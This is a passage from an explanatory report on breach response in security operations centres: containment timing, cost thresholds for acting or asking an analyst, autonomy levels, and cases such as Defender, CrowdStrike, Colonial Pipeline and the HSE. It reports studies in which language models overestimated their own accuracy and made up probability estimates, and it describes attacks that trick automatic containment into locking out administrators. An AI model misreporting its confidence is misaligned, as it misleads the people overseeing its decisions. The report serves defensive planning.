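Carrying out a response may take one click or several days. In one Sophos case, an attacker stole employees' logins with fake sign-in pages, and the company was slow to reset them. The attacker stayed logged in and nearly a week later sent another wave of fake messages from an employee's real address. By the end, the attack had affected more than a fifth of the workforce. Sophos blames weak login settings and "misjudged corporate priorities around credential resets". Automatic approval would not have helped much if the company had still put off the resets.

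The steps together can take far longer than a breakout. The outsourcing company Capita took 58 hours to isolate a compromised machine in 2023, according to Britain's data protection regulator. Palo Alto Networks recommends automating containment "to reduce response time from hours to minutes", which suggests that response times of hours are common among the organisations it helps.

### Planning for 27 seconds or for 29 minutes

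If the freight company designed its defences around the fastest recorded breakout, 27 seconds, nobody would have time to read an alert, let alone approve a response. Even an AI agent such as CORTEX would be too slow. The software would have to isolate a laptop because a single rule had fired or a fast classifier had given the alert a high score. If the company had the invented SOC's alerts and original triage tool, isolating a machine at every escalation would cause about 200 needless isolations a day. The company would do better to act automatically only on the few kinds of alert that are almost always right, and to restrict in advance what any one laptop can reach.

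A 29-minute breakout leaves room for a person, though not much:

- the alert goes off 3 minutes after the first login
- the AI agent investigates for 2.5 minutes
- the alert waits 7 minutes for the analyst
- the analyst reads the findings for 10 minutes
- isolating the laptop takes 1 minute

That adds up to 23.5 minutes, leaving less than six to spare. A call to a manager would probably use those up, so the night analyst must be able to isolate a laptop without asking for approval. The company would also need a default action that the system takes by itself if nobody answers within a set time. Here the software might isolate the laptop if the analyst has not responded 20 minutes after the first login.

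Under this second design, many intruders will reach a second machine before the company acts, because many move faster than average. That doesn't mean the company will lose its data. With most intruders, it would still have an hour or more to isolate two or three machines instead of one. With the fastest, it would have to rely on automatic action and the limits it had already set.

In the invented example, the night analyst read the only alert and gave it a low priority, so neither a quick approval nor a default action for unanswered alerts would have kept the intruder off the clerk's laptop.

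### How long each decision can wait

Breakout time sets the deadline only for decisions that can prevent a breakout. Later decisions have different deadlines, some of which don't depend on how fast the intruder moves. The times below are rough estimates, based on the figures above where available.

| Decision | Time it usually allows | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Minutes | An intruder keeps moving while a real alert waits |
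| Contain: isolate a device or disable an account | Minutes | The average breakout takes 29 minutes |
| Shut down a service | Hours | The fastest quarter of intruders steal data in 72 minutes, but most take longer |
| Report to regulators or customers | Hours to days | Legal deadlines |
| Pay an extortionist | Days | The criminals' deadline and the risk that they publish the data |
| Accuse an employee | Days to weeks | The time a fair investigation needs |
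| Restore systems | Days to weeks | Lost business, weighed against the risk that the intruder is still inside |

The argument from speed is strong for the first two rows. It also applies to the third when an intruder is already copying data or ransomware is already spreading, as the freight company discovered during its hour of telephone calls. It is weak for the remaining rows. In about half of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed data theft, criminals published the data within 19.5 days, so a board usually has time to meet before it decides whether to pay. An employee under suspicion may still have access to the company's systems, but the company can disable the account in minutes and then take weeks to consider the accusation.

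## A rule for dividing decisions between software and people

Whether software should wait for a person before containing a breach depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, as well as on how fast the intruder is moving. Isolating an office laptop and disconnecting the server that runs a factory's production line are both containment measures that may have to happen within minutes, but disconnecting the server by mistake stops the factory, whereas isolating the laptop by mistake interrupts one employee's work. Simple arithmetic can put harm and speed on the same scale so that they can be compared.

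The basic method is to compare the expected cost of giving a task to a person with that of giving it to a machine. Expected cost is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) made this comparison for failure detection in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the frequency of failures. For a breach, the comparison also has to include the harm an intruder can do while the software waits for a person to answer.

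### If the reviewer is always right

Suppose software has found what looks like an intrusion. It can contain the intrusion at once or ask an analyst first. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p: the probability that the intrusion is real
- C: the cost of acting wrongly, which means containing something harmless
- D: the damage that a real intruder adds while the software waits
- h: the cost of the review, which is mostly the analyst's time

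Assume for now that the analyst never makes a mistake. If the software acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks, the organisation always pays h, and it also pays D if the intrusion is real, which makes pD + h. Acting at once is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pD + h

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the threshold above which the software should act:

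p > (C − h) / (C + D)

The table applies this to the laptop and the factory server, with £20 for the review. The prices are invented.

| | Laptop | Factory control server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly, C | £200 | £2 million |
| Damage added by waiting, D | £20,000 | £500,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | about 1% | about 80% |
| The same threshold if waiting did no damage | 90% | 99.999% |

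The software should isolate the laptop even if the chance of a breach is only 2%. It should get a person's approval before disconnecting the factory server unless the chance of a breach is at least 80%.

The last row shows how much depends on D, the damage from waiting. When D is zero, the threshold becomes 1 − h/C. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that can either act on a decision or pass it to a person. The paper assumes that the only loss from escalating is the person's effort, which is reasonable for approving a loan. If an organisation used this formula in a breach, its software would refer the decision on almost every laptop to a person while intruders moved on to the next machine.

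Software can also close the alert and do nothing. If nobody stops a real intrusion, the organisation loses a further L on top of D. Asking a perfect reviewer is worth the £20 when pL is greater than h. If L is £200,000 for the laptop, the software should close the alert when p is below 0.01%, ask the reviewer when p is between 0.01% and about 1%, and isolate the laptop when p is higher.

The £20,000 figure is too high as an average for the damage from waiting, which is why these thresholds seem to conflict with the earlier case against isolating a machine at every escalation. Nearly 5% of the invented SOC's escalations were real, well above 1%. But with ten real alerts a day, losing £20,000 on each would come to £73 million a year, which is absurd for a company with 900 employees. Many real alerts come from the same intrusion, or from one that would have done little in the next half hour.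 D has to be an average over all the real alerts of that kind, and at these odds asking becomes cheaper once that average falls below about £3,650.

### If the reviewer makes mistakes

Reviewers can approve a wrong action or refuse a right one. Let f be the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong action and m the chance that the reviewer refuses a right one. Asking now has an expected cost of h + (1 − p)fC + p(D + mL). The software should act at once when the left side here is smaller than the right side:

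(1 − p)(1 − f)C < p(D + mL) + h

The left side is the loss the reviewer would prevent by stopping wrong actions. The right side is the loss from delay and refused containment, plus the analyst's time.

Begimher and colleagues' figures for experienced analysts suggest values of about 12.5% for m and 25% for f. With these values, and L at £5 million for the factory server, the threshold for acting without approval falls from 80% to 57%. An imperfect reviewer is still often worth asking, but over a narrower range.

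If a reviewer approves everything, f is 1 and m is 0. The left side becomes zero and the right side is pD + h, so the review adds only delay and its own cost. Reviewers who trust a tool too much can come close to this. Removing such a reviewer saves the delay but does not make the action worthwhile. If there is a 10% chance that the factory intrusion is real, disconnecting the server has an expected cost of about £1.8 million with or without this reviewer, compared with £550,000 for doing nothing. The factory should take the action only if it has a reviewer who is able to refuse.

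More review can also mean more missed attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this, assuming that an analyst recognises 90% of real attacks. When analysts can review only 12% of alerts, the software and analysts together act on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When analysts review everything, those figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Full review misses 86 more attacks per thousand but prevents 119 wrong actions per thousand harmless events.

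Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. This example assumes that 5% of alerts are real and leaves out the delay and the analysts' time. For the laptop, full review would save about £23 per alert by preventing wrong isolations but lose about £860 per alert through missed attacks. For the factory server, it would save about £226,000 and lose about £21,500. So people should review every proposed disconnection of the server, but the company would lose money if they reviewed every proposed disconnection of a laptop.

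The values of f and m also depend on who is on duty. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a blinded study in which four analysts at one organisation made 13,798 decisions. On the same queue, one analyst escalated 62% of alerts, another 24% and a third 17%. Some of this gap may reflect caution rather than error, since analysts could mark an alert as needing more information. On a different queue, which software had ranked well, two analysts escalated only real threats. Four analysts are too few to give reliable values for f or m, but the differences between them are a good reason for a SOC to measure its own.

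D also changes during the night. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that can pass cases to a limited number of experts, and treats the cost of asking as varying with the queue. Under the earlier queueing formula, waiting and reading together take five times as long when the analyst is busy 90% of the time as when the analyst is busy half the time. If the £500,000 for the factory server assumed the shorter delay, and damage grows in proportion to time, D rises to £2.5 million and the threshold, with a perfect reviewer, falls from 80% to 44%. On a busy night, the rule would therefore have software disconnect a factory even when the alert is more likely false than true. Keeping someone free to review alerts about critical servers would be better.

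The software can also keep working after it asks a person for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself, ask a person, or do both. In its worked example, an agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed, because a successful search means it no longer has to wait for a reply. The agent should ask immediately if interrupting the person causes little disruption, but only after six failed searches if the disruption is very large. In a SOC, an agent could request approval early and keep collecting evidence, so that the analyst has more evidence when they open the alert.

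### Where the rule strains

The rule depends on the true probability of an intrusion, but a tool supplies only an estimate. A bad estimate does little harm if it is far from the threshold. If a tool reports a 60% chance of an intrusion on the laptop and the true figure is 30%, isolating the laptop is right either way. The same 30-point error is expensive for the factory server. If the tool reports 90% and the true figure is 60%, the software will disconnect the server at an expected cost of £800,000, when asking a person would have cost about £300,000.

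DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a bigger bias raises it further. They also tested eight language models on hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film recommendations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

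Telling the models how much worse a wrong answer was than asking helped some of them. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, the share of cases in which it chose correctly between acting and asking rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family barely improved until it had both this information and time to reason. After special training, it followed the threshold rule almost perfectly, but only when the prompt included an estimate of how likely its prediction was to be correct. Without that estimate, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. None of these tasks involved security, and stronger models now exist. Even so, a SOC would be wise to estimate p from its own record of past alerts and apply the threshold in ordinary code, rather than let a language model decide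 when to act.

**One mistake on many machines.** The rule counts the cost of each action separately, which underestimates the total when one mistake triggers many actions. If a faulty detection rule flags a routine software update as an intrusion, all 900 of a company's laptops may look infected on the same morning. Isolating them at £200 each would cost £180,000, but the real cost would be much higher, because employees who lose a laptop can usually borrow another and that morning there would be none to borrow. The number of alerts would not be evidence of a real intrusion, because a single mistake produced them all.

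A company should treat such a batch as a single decision with a much larger C. It could let the software isolate up to a set number of laptops, then require a person's approval for any more. But ransomware can also hit hundreds of machines at once, so the request has to reach someone who will answer quickly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for a related problem, in which one unreviewed error feeds into later unreviewed actions, so the average harm per action grows as the agent does more on its own. In one example, the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet total cost is lowest when people review about a fifth of the actions. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, people should review everything. The formula has no separate term for damage done while the agent waits, so that last result wouldn't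 suit the laptop.

The rule can favour the wrong action when an attacker wants the response, because it assumes that containing a real intrusion is always right. Suppose a criminal learns that a certain pattern of network traffic makes the software disconnect the factory server. He can then stop the production line by sending that traffic, without gaining control of the server. The attack is real, so p is close to 100%, and the rule favours disconnecting the server, which is what he wants. For an action like this, p should be the probability that the action will help.

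Attackers can also exploit the order in which a SOC handles its alerts. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) warns that fixed priorities are easy for an adaptive attacker to exploit. Its method, which trains the defender against a simulated adaptive attacker, clearly outperformed simpler priorities in case studies of intrusion and fraud detection. Giving the decision to a person doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker can steer cases towards a less reliable decision-maker or overload a good one (*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, 2025). For example, a few hundred fake alerts just before the real one could overload a night analyst.

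A 1% chance of losing £100 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £1 million. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt should not treat them as equal, because it could not undo the harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) deals with this by sending every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is. The agent must also ask a person when its confidence is low or the cost exceeds a set limit.

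A rule based only on whether an action is reversible works well for deleting files. In a breach, however, waiting can also do permanent harm, because nobody can take back customer records that an intruder has copied. Such a rule can protect a replaceable file while the intruder takes the customer database. The rule has to compare the permanent harm from acting with the permanent harm from waiting.

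A company can often avoid the problem by choosing a less disruptive action. For example, it could block only the factory server's connection to the office network, which would let the production line keep running. If this would stop the intruder equally well and a mistaken block would cost only £20,000, the threshold for acting without approval falls from 80% to about 4%. This change helps the company far more than a slightly more accurate tool could.

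**Harm to outsiders.** C and D include only what somebody has counted. If the freight company shuts down its booking service, a hospital may receive medicines late, and the company may not count that harm. C is then too low, and the software will shut the service down too readily. Customers also bear much of the harm when an intruder copies their records, and if the company leaves that out of D, the software will wait too long.

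A manager who approves the action has the same incentives as whoever set the prices, so approval alone does not correct this. But the manager can be asked afterwards to justify the choice to the people it harmed.

The freight company could enter £50,000 as the cost of wrongly accusing the accounts clerk of selling her password. That might cover a legal settlement, but it doesn't measure the wrong done to her. Someone who thinks the accusation too risky would enter a higher figure, and someone who thinks it justified would enter a lower one, so the calculation would only reflect the judgement they had already made.

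### Grounds for keeping a decision with a person

Each of these weak points gives a reason to reserve a decision for a person, even if the cost rule favours automatic action:

- Nobody has checked the tool's estimates for this kind of event, and an error in them could change the decision.
- One mistake could affect many systems before anyone notices.
- An attacker would gain from triggering the action.
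- Acting could do permanent harm that is worse than the harm from waiting.
- People outside the organisation would bear much of the harm and deserve an explanation.
- There is no honest way to price a mistake.

If none of these applies, the organisation can follow the cost rule. Isolating one laptop usually meets none of them. Accusing an employee always meets the last one, and accusing an outside contractor meets at least the last two.

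Reserving a decision for a person is useful only if that person has enough time and information to refuse as well as approve. If an intruder will finish before anyone can answer, waiting for an answer means accepting the loss. People can avoid this by deciding in advance. A factory's managers and engineers might agree in March that software may disconnect the control server only if the server's files start to become unreadable. If that happens at 3am in October, the software carries out a decision they made when they had time to think.

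### Levels of autonomy

Published schemes mostly assign a level of autonomy to each kind of task instead of calculating a threshold. An early example, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), separates four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The freight company's AI agent, for instance, collected and analysed the evidence by itself but left the choice to the night analyst. The model is a general design framework with no prices, so a SOC still needs something like the cost rule to choose its levels. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which is one reason f and m may change after a SOC installs a new tool.

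Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapt the levels used for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand.
- Level 1: AI ranks alerts and recommends actions, and analysts make the decisions.
- Level 2: AI prepares a response but waits for approval before a critical action, such as isolating an important server.
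- Level 3: AI isolates infected computers and blocks malicious addresses by itself, and brings in analysts for unusual cases.
- Level 4: AI runs the response from start to finish, including recovery, and analysts audit it afterwards.

They also propose scoring how much autonomy a task should have, from 0 to 1, with the formula 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). C here is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all on the same scale, and the two λs are weights. If trust reaches 1, (1 − T) is zero and the task gets full autonomy, however risky it is. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, even a task with maximum complexity and risk scores 0.9, which is Level 4. The formula also has no term for delay, so the score is the same whether an intruder needs 27 seconds or a week. It is useful as a reminder that risk should limit autonomy, but it shouldn't be used to decide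 whether software may disconnect a factory.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their approach in war games on a simulated port, with ten defenders against four attackers. The attackers targeted the port's depth sensors, an iron-ore conveyor belt and an autonomous train. An AI assistant called CyberAlly worked mostly at Level 2 and gained more freedom on routine tasks as analysts came to trust it. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes had to reverse CyberAlly's mistaken blocks. The simulation results are encouraging for the assistant but are weaker evidence for the levels, because the case study doesn't compare different levels on the same attacks.

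The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser takes a more practical approach in his Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for SANS. It is a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row gives a separate level of autonomy to five classes of action:

- Read: looking at data, which changes nothing but may expose it
- Write: changing something in a way that the organisation can usually reverse, such as isolating a computer
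- Send: sending a message, which nobody can unsend
- Spend: using money or other resources, which may be gone before anyone notices
- Delete: removing something, perhaps for good

The levels run from Manual, where a person does all the work, through Advisory, Supervised and Conditional to Independent, where a person only audits the results. Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. An agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox independently but need approval for each deletion. As with the gentler action for the factory server, quarantining the emails instead could let the agent work alone, because an administrator could restore any it had removed by mistake.

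The class alone can't set the level, since isolating the laptop and isolating the factory server are both writes. Zeltser also compares how far a mistake could spread with how quickly someone could reverse it. Like Mohsin and colleagues, he leaves out the damage from waiting. If an intruder is copying files and the only way to stop it is hard to reverse, the matrix points to approval even when approval will come too late.

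The rule's best feature may be that permission expires. An agent earns autonomy through its record, keeps it only until a set date, and can lose it sooner if, say, it wrongly removes two emails in a quarter. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that approval points for AI agents in general depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that agents that have proved reliable need less approval. Both proposals are untested.

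### Learning to defer

Researchers have also tried to have software learn from past cases which new ones it should decide and which it should pass to a person, an approach called learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* credits the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Such a system can use different thresholds for different kinds of cases. If analysts are good at judging odd logins but poor at judging suspicious files, it can send them the logins and handle more of the files itself.

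These methods have been tested numerically more than the autonomy levels have, but not in conditions much like a working SOC. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) used two public sets of network data to test a system that learns from analysts' feedback. The system ranked critical alerts 13% to 16% more accurately than the comparison systems on one set and 60% to 67% more accurately on the other. On the first set, it also passed 37% fewer alerts to people. *A2C* (2024) tested a system in which the AI can decide, defer to an expert, or explore a difficult case with one. Joint exploration beat the AI alone, but the experts were simulated.

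*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) comes closer to a real team's problem, using fraud alerts. It accounts for the cost of each kind of error and the number of cases people can handle, and tests six combinations of alert volume and relative cost. People see only the cases that an alert model has already flagged, so they can't correct anything the model missed. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has a similar limit because it gets feedback only on the cases it passes to an expert. If such a system wrongly closes a certain kind of alert, it may never get the feedback needed to correct the mistake. A SOC can reduce this risk by having analysts check a sample of the closures, as Sophos did with AACT.

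Learning to defer needs many past cases with known outcomes. A large SOC has enough cases of odd logins and suspicious files, but it may have only one or two of shutting down a critical service. A company that has never faced a ransom demand has no cases from which software could learn when to leave the decision about payment to the board.

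## Containment: which actions can run without approval

Containment can range from blocking one internet address to shutting down a hospital's computer systems, so an organisation has to decide for each action whether its software may take it without approval. The table ranks eight common actions roughly by how many people a mistake would affect and how hard it would be to undo.

| Action | What it does | How to undo it | What a mistake costs | Who can judge that cost |
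|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Stops traffic to and from one internet address | Remove the block, in seconds | Staff can't reach a website or supplier | SOC analyst |
| End a session | Logs a user out | The user logs in again | A few minutes and some unsaved work | SOC analyst |
| Isolate a laptop | Cuts its connections, except to security tools | Release it, in minutes | One employee can't work online | SOC analyst |
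| Disable an ordinary account | Locks one person out of every company system | Re-enable it, in minutes | One employee can't work | SOC analyst or the employee's manager |
| Disable an administrator | Removes the power to change systems, and stops programs that run under the account | Re-enable it, if another administrator can still log in | Scheduled jobs fail and the response may stall | IT operations |
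| Isolate a server | Cuts off everyone who uses it | Reconnect it and repair interrupted work | A business service stops | The manager who runs that service |
| Cut a site's network | Disconnects an office, factory or hospital | Reconnect in stages, over hours or days | Most work at the site stops | Site manager and executives |
| Stop production or care | Halts physical work | Restart safely, over days or longer | Shortages, or delayed treatment | Engineers or clinicians, with executives |

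The order is only a guide. An address can belong to a cloud provider that hosts thousands of websites, and a laptop can be the one a dispatcher uses to send out every lorry. The mildest actions may also achieve little. If a SOC ends an intruder's session but leaves the stolen password working, the intruder can log in again.

The last column matters most for approval. An analyst knows roughly what isolating a laptop will disrupt, but usually has no idea what will stop if a server goes offline. Requiring that analyst to approve the server's isolation adds human review without the knowledge needed to make the decision. At the freight company, only the operations staff knew that the overnight route planning ran under the administrator account.

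### Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that covers laptops, servers, accounts and email. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains intruders without human approval. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from these sources into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and cuts them off. One suspicious file or address is not enough to trigger containment. The models used for this judgement include decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

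Defender can disable an account or "contain" the user, which leaves the account active but stops protected machines from accepting the intruder's connections. It can also block communication with a suspicious device. In May 2026 Microsoft added a preview of automatic isolation, which cuts a compromised device off from the network for a limited time and then releases it automatically. So far this works only on workstations.

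Some servers are too important to isolate completely. Much of a company stops working without its directory servers, for example. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, explains that Defender instead blocks only the network functions the attacker is using on such a server. Similarly, blocking the factory server's link to the office lets the production line keep running.

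Microsoft says it keeps the precision of Defender's containment actions at 99% or higher, based on real production data. Precision is the share of detections that turn out to be right, so at most one in a hundred should be a false alarm. It doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses. The figure is Microsoft's own, and an average can hide large differences between customers. If Defender makes one false detection a year at each of two companies, its precision is 99% at the one where it also detects 99 real attacks, but 50% at the one where it detects a single real attack. One detection can also lead Defender to cut off several machines and accounts.

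Microsoft has published a timeline of how Defender isolated one laptop at QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Defender decided to isolate the laptop 102 seconds after raising its first serious alerts, and finished isolating it 26 seconds later. No analyst had to act, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the laptop.

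That is far quicker than the 23.5 minutes for human approval in the freight company's plan, though still too slow to stop the 27-second record breakout. But the time is measured from the first detection, and the employee had opened the file at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, according to the timeline. The intruder also didn't try to reach another machine before the isolation, so we can't know whether a person would have been too late. Microsoft chose this case to promote a new feature, and one success doesn't show how often it works.

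### Exclusions and reversal

An organisation can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic containment, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. Microsoft advises against this because an intruder may use whatever has been exempted. Customers who want to turn off the whole feature must open a support case and give a reason, and they still get alerts after it is off.

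According to Microsoft's instructions, attack disruption can act without manual approval even on device groups set to "Semi - require approval for all folders". An administrator could reasonably misread that name as meaning that a person must approve every action. To exempt a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "No automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for them. A company that believes its analysts approve every isolation should therefore test the setting on a spare laptop.

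An analyst can easily reverse containment by opening the incident, selecting the laptop or account and releasing it. Deciding when to release it is harder. Microsoft warns that doing so too early could let the attacker resume. A strong suspicion is enough to isolate a laptop, but the person who releases it needs good reason to believe that the intruder has gone, not just a complaint from an employee who wants it back.

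Other software can also undo containment by accident. Some companies run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account. If Defender disables the clerk's account at midnight, such a script might enable it again an hour later, while the intruder still has her password.

### When security software causes the harm

On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender changed what one of its rules matched. The rule was meant to stop Office documents from running certain dangerous commands, but after the update it also matched harmless files, mostly the shortcuts people click to open programs, and Defender deleted them. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), Microsoft's account of the incident, reports that the update affected only customers who had set the rule to block, not those who had set it to audit,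 which records a match without acting on it.

Microsoft corrected the rule quickly, but that didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. It had to write a recovery script, which at first recreated Start-menu links for only some of the affected programs and was in its fifth version by 23 January. The programs themselves were still there, so the harm was mostly lost time. The incident still shows why deletion needs stricter limits than isolation, because releasing a wrongly isolated laptop restores it completely. Customers had also approved one version of the rule and then received a different one in an update. Security companies update their rules too often for anyone to approve each change, so a limit on how many files or machines a rule can affect in an hour would be more practical.

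The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was far larger, but it was caused by a faulty update, not by a decision by software or a person to contain a suspected attack. CrowdStrike had sent out new detection rules for Falcon, its EDR product. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule needed 21 fields of data about an event, but Falcon supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing field. Earlier tests had missed the fault because their rules accepted any value in that field, so Falcon never had to read it.

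CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and corrected it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). In those 78 minutes the update reached an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Most of the affected hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than two days.

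The case still matters for automatic containment, because a faulty containment rule could spread in the same way. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to small groups of machines first and checks the results before continuing. It also gives customers more control over when they receive them. Staged releases delay protection for some customers. The July update targeted techniques that attackers had just begun to use, and under a staged release some companies would have waited longer for it. That delay seems justified given that the update crashed 8.5 million machines.

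The closest case involving AI is much smaller, and it involved Microsoft Defender's automatic containment rather than a language-model agent. In spring 2025 an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts didn't realise Defender was doing this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). The containment was correct, but it wasted the security team's time. A clear message to the analysts when Defender acted would have prevented most of that.

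Enriquez (2026), the security researcher who described this incident, then showed that an attacker could cause such disruption on purpose. His *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* is named after the technique. He built a test network with 18 user identities and imitated an intruder across them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. CSO Online reports that Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator, which left nobody able to manage the network.

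This was a small laboratory network, and an attacker who can imitate an intrusion across many accounts already has extensive access. But a real company's administrators could be locked out just when it needs them. The company could exempt one or two emergency accounts from automatic containment, keep their passwords in a safe, and treat any login to them as an alarm, since nobody would use them day to day. Exempting every administrator would leave the accounts an intruder most wants outside that protection.

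### Shutdowns that people chose

People can also shut down too much, and for the largest actions they often have to decide with very little information. Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the east coast of the United States. Shortly before 5am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its office network. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate the next month that the employee informed a control-room supervisor, who ordered a halt, and that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10am.

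The staff knew that criminals were in the office network but not whether they could also reach the systems that control the pipeline, so they stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading there. Mandiant, which investigated for the company, later reported no evidence that the intruders had got that far. The pipeline restarted on 12 May, after panic buying had emptied many petrol stations.

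The decision should be judged by what the supervisor knew at the time. An intruder in control of a fuel pipeline could cause a spill or an explosion, and the supervisor couldn't rule that out in an hour. With better preparation, though, Colonial might have kept some fuel moving by quickly separating the two networks and confirming that the control systems were clean. In 2022 the American pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial hadn't planned properly for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand.

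Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), faced a similar choice a week after Colonial. Early on 14 May 2021, hospitals began to report that ransomware had made their systems unusable. The HSE didn't know how far the attackers had got, so it switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), PwC's review for the HSE's board, found that staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and had to work on paper. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, but the HSE needed until September to restore nearly everything.

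When the HSE had to decide whether to shut down its network, ransomware was already running and could have reached more hospitals if the network had stayed connected, so the shutdown was probably right. The HSE had a better opportunity to contain the attack after someone opened a malicious spreadsheet on one workstation eight weeks earlier. On 31 March, antivirus software on that workstation detected two tools that intruders commonly use, but the HSE had set the software to monitor rather than block. Automatically blocking the tools or isolating the workstation would have inconvenienced one employee, and it might have stopped the attack before it spread through the national health service. PwC also describes a hospital and a government department that spotted the same attackers and stopped them before any ransomware ran.

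In a more recent example from manufacturing, Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems after an attack at the end of August 2025, and its factories began a phased restart only in October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of major attacks, put the loss at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. The company has published too little about what its managers knew for outsiders to judge whether a smaller shutdown would have worked. But many of the businesses that lost money in the shutdown had no part in the decision, which is a good reason for an executive to make it and answer for it.

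### Acting at once or watching first

The cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US argued in joint advice from 2020, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, that fast containment can be a mistake. Defenders who start repairing a machine before copying its memory and logs may destroy the evidence of what the intruder did. If they block the intruder's addresses or reset passwords too early, the intruder learns that someone has noticed. An intruder who has a second way in can then go quiet and use it later.

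Microsoft describes an intrusion at a public-sector organisation in June 2025 that fits this pattern. After losing the use of one administrator account, the attacker tried password resets and backup credentials. Containing that account was still worthwhile, but a team that closed the incident then would have missed the rest of the attack.

Watching an intruder has its own risks. NIST's 2012 guidance on incident response warned that an intruder left in place can quickly gain more access or attack other systems, and that an organisation which knowingly allows this may be liable for the damage. Watching also requires skilled people who can see everything the intruder does. A company whose directory servers don't all send logs to its SIEM can't see everything, so watching would only give the intruder more time.

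Defenders can resolve part of the disagreement by choosing their action carefully. Isolating a laptop through security software leaves it switched on, so its memory survives and analysts can still examine it remotely. Cutting the power destroys that evidence, and wiping the laptop destroys even more. Isolation still warns the intruder, who will notice the lost connection.

How quickly to isolate a machine also depends on the kind of attack. Ransomware can do most of its damage in a night, so there is little to gain by waiting. Spies often stay for months. If investigators find a spy who has been inside for 100 days, spending another few hours finding the other stolen accounts may add little harm and let them cut off all of the spy's access at once. The software should therefore normally isolate a newly infected laptop immediately. An experienced incident lead should be the one to decide to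 wait, and should have to set a time limit and name the event that will end the wait, such as the intruder starting to copy customer records.

Automatic containment can interfere with a plan to monitor a device. If the incident lead decides to watch a laptop for three hours, Defender may isolate it after two minutes unless the team exempts it first. The team then has to remember to remove the exemption.

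### Factories, pipelines and hospitals

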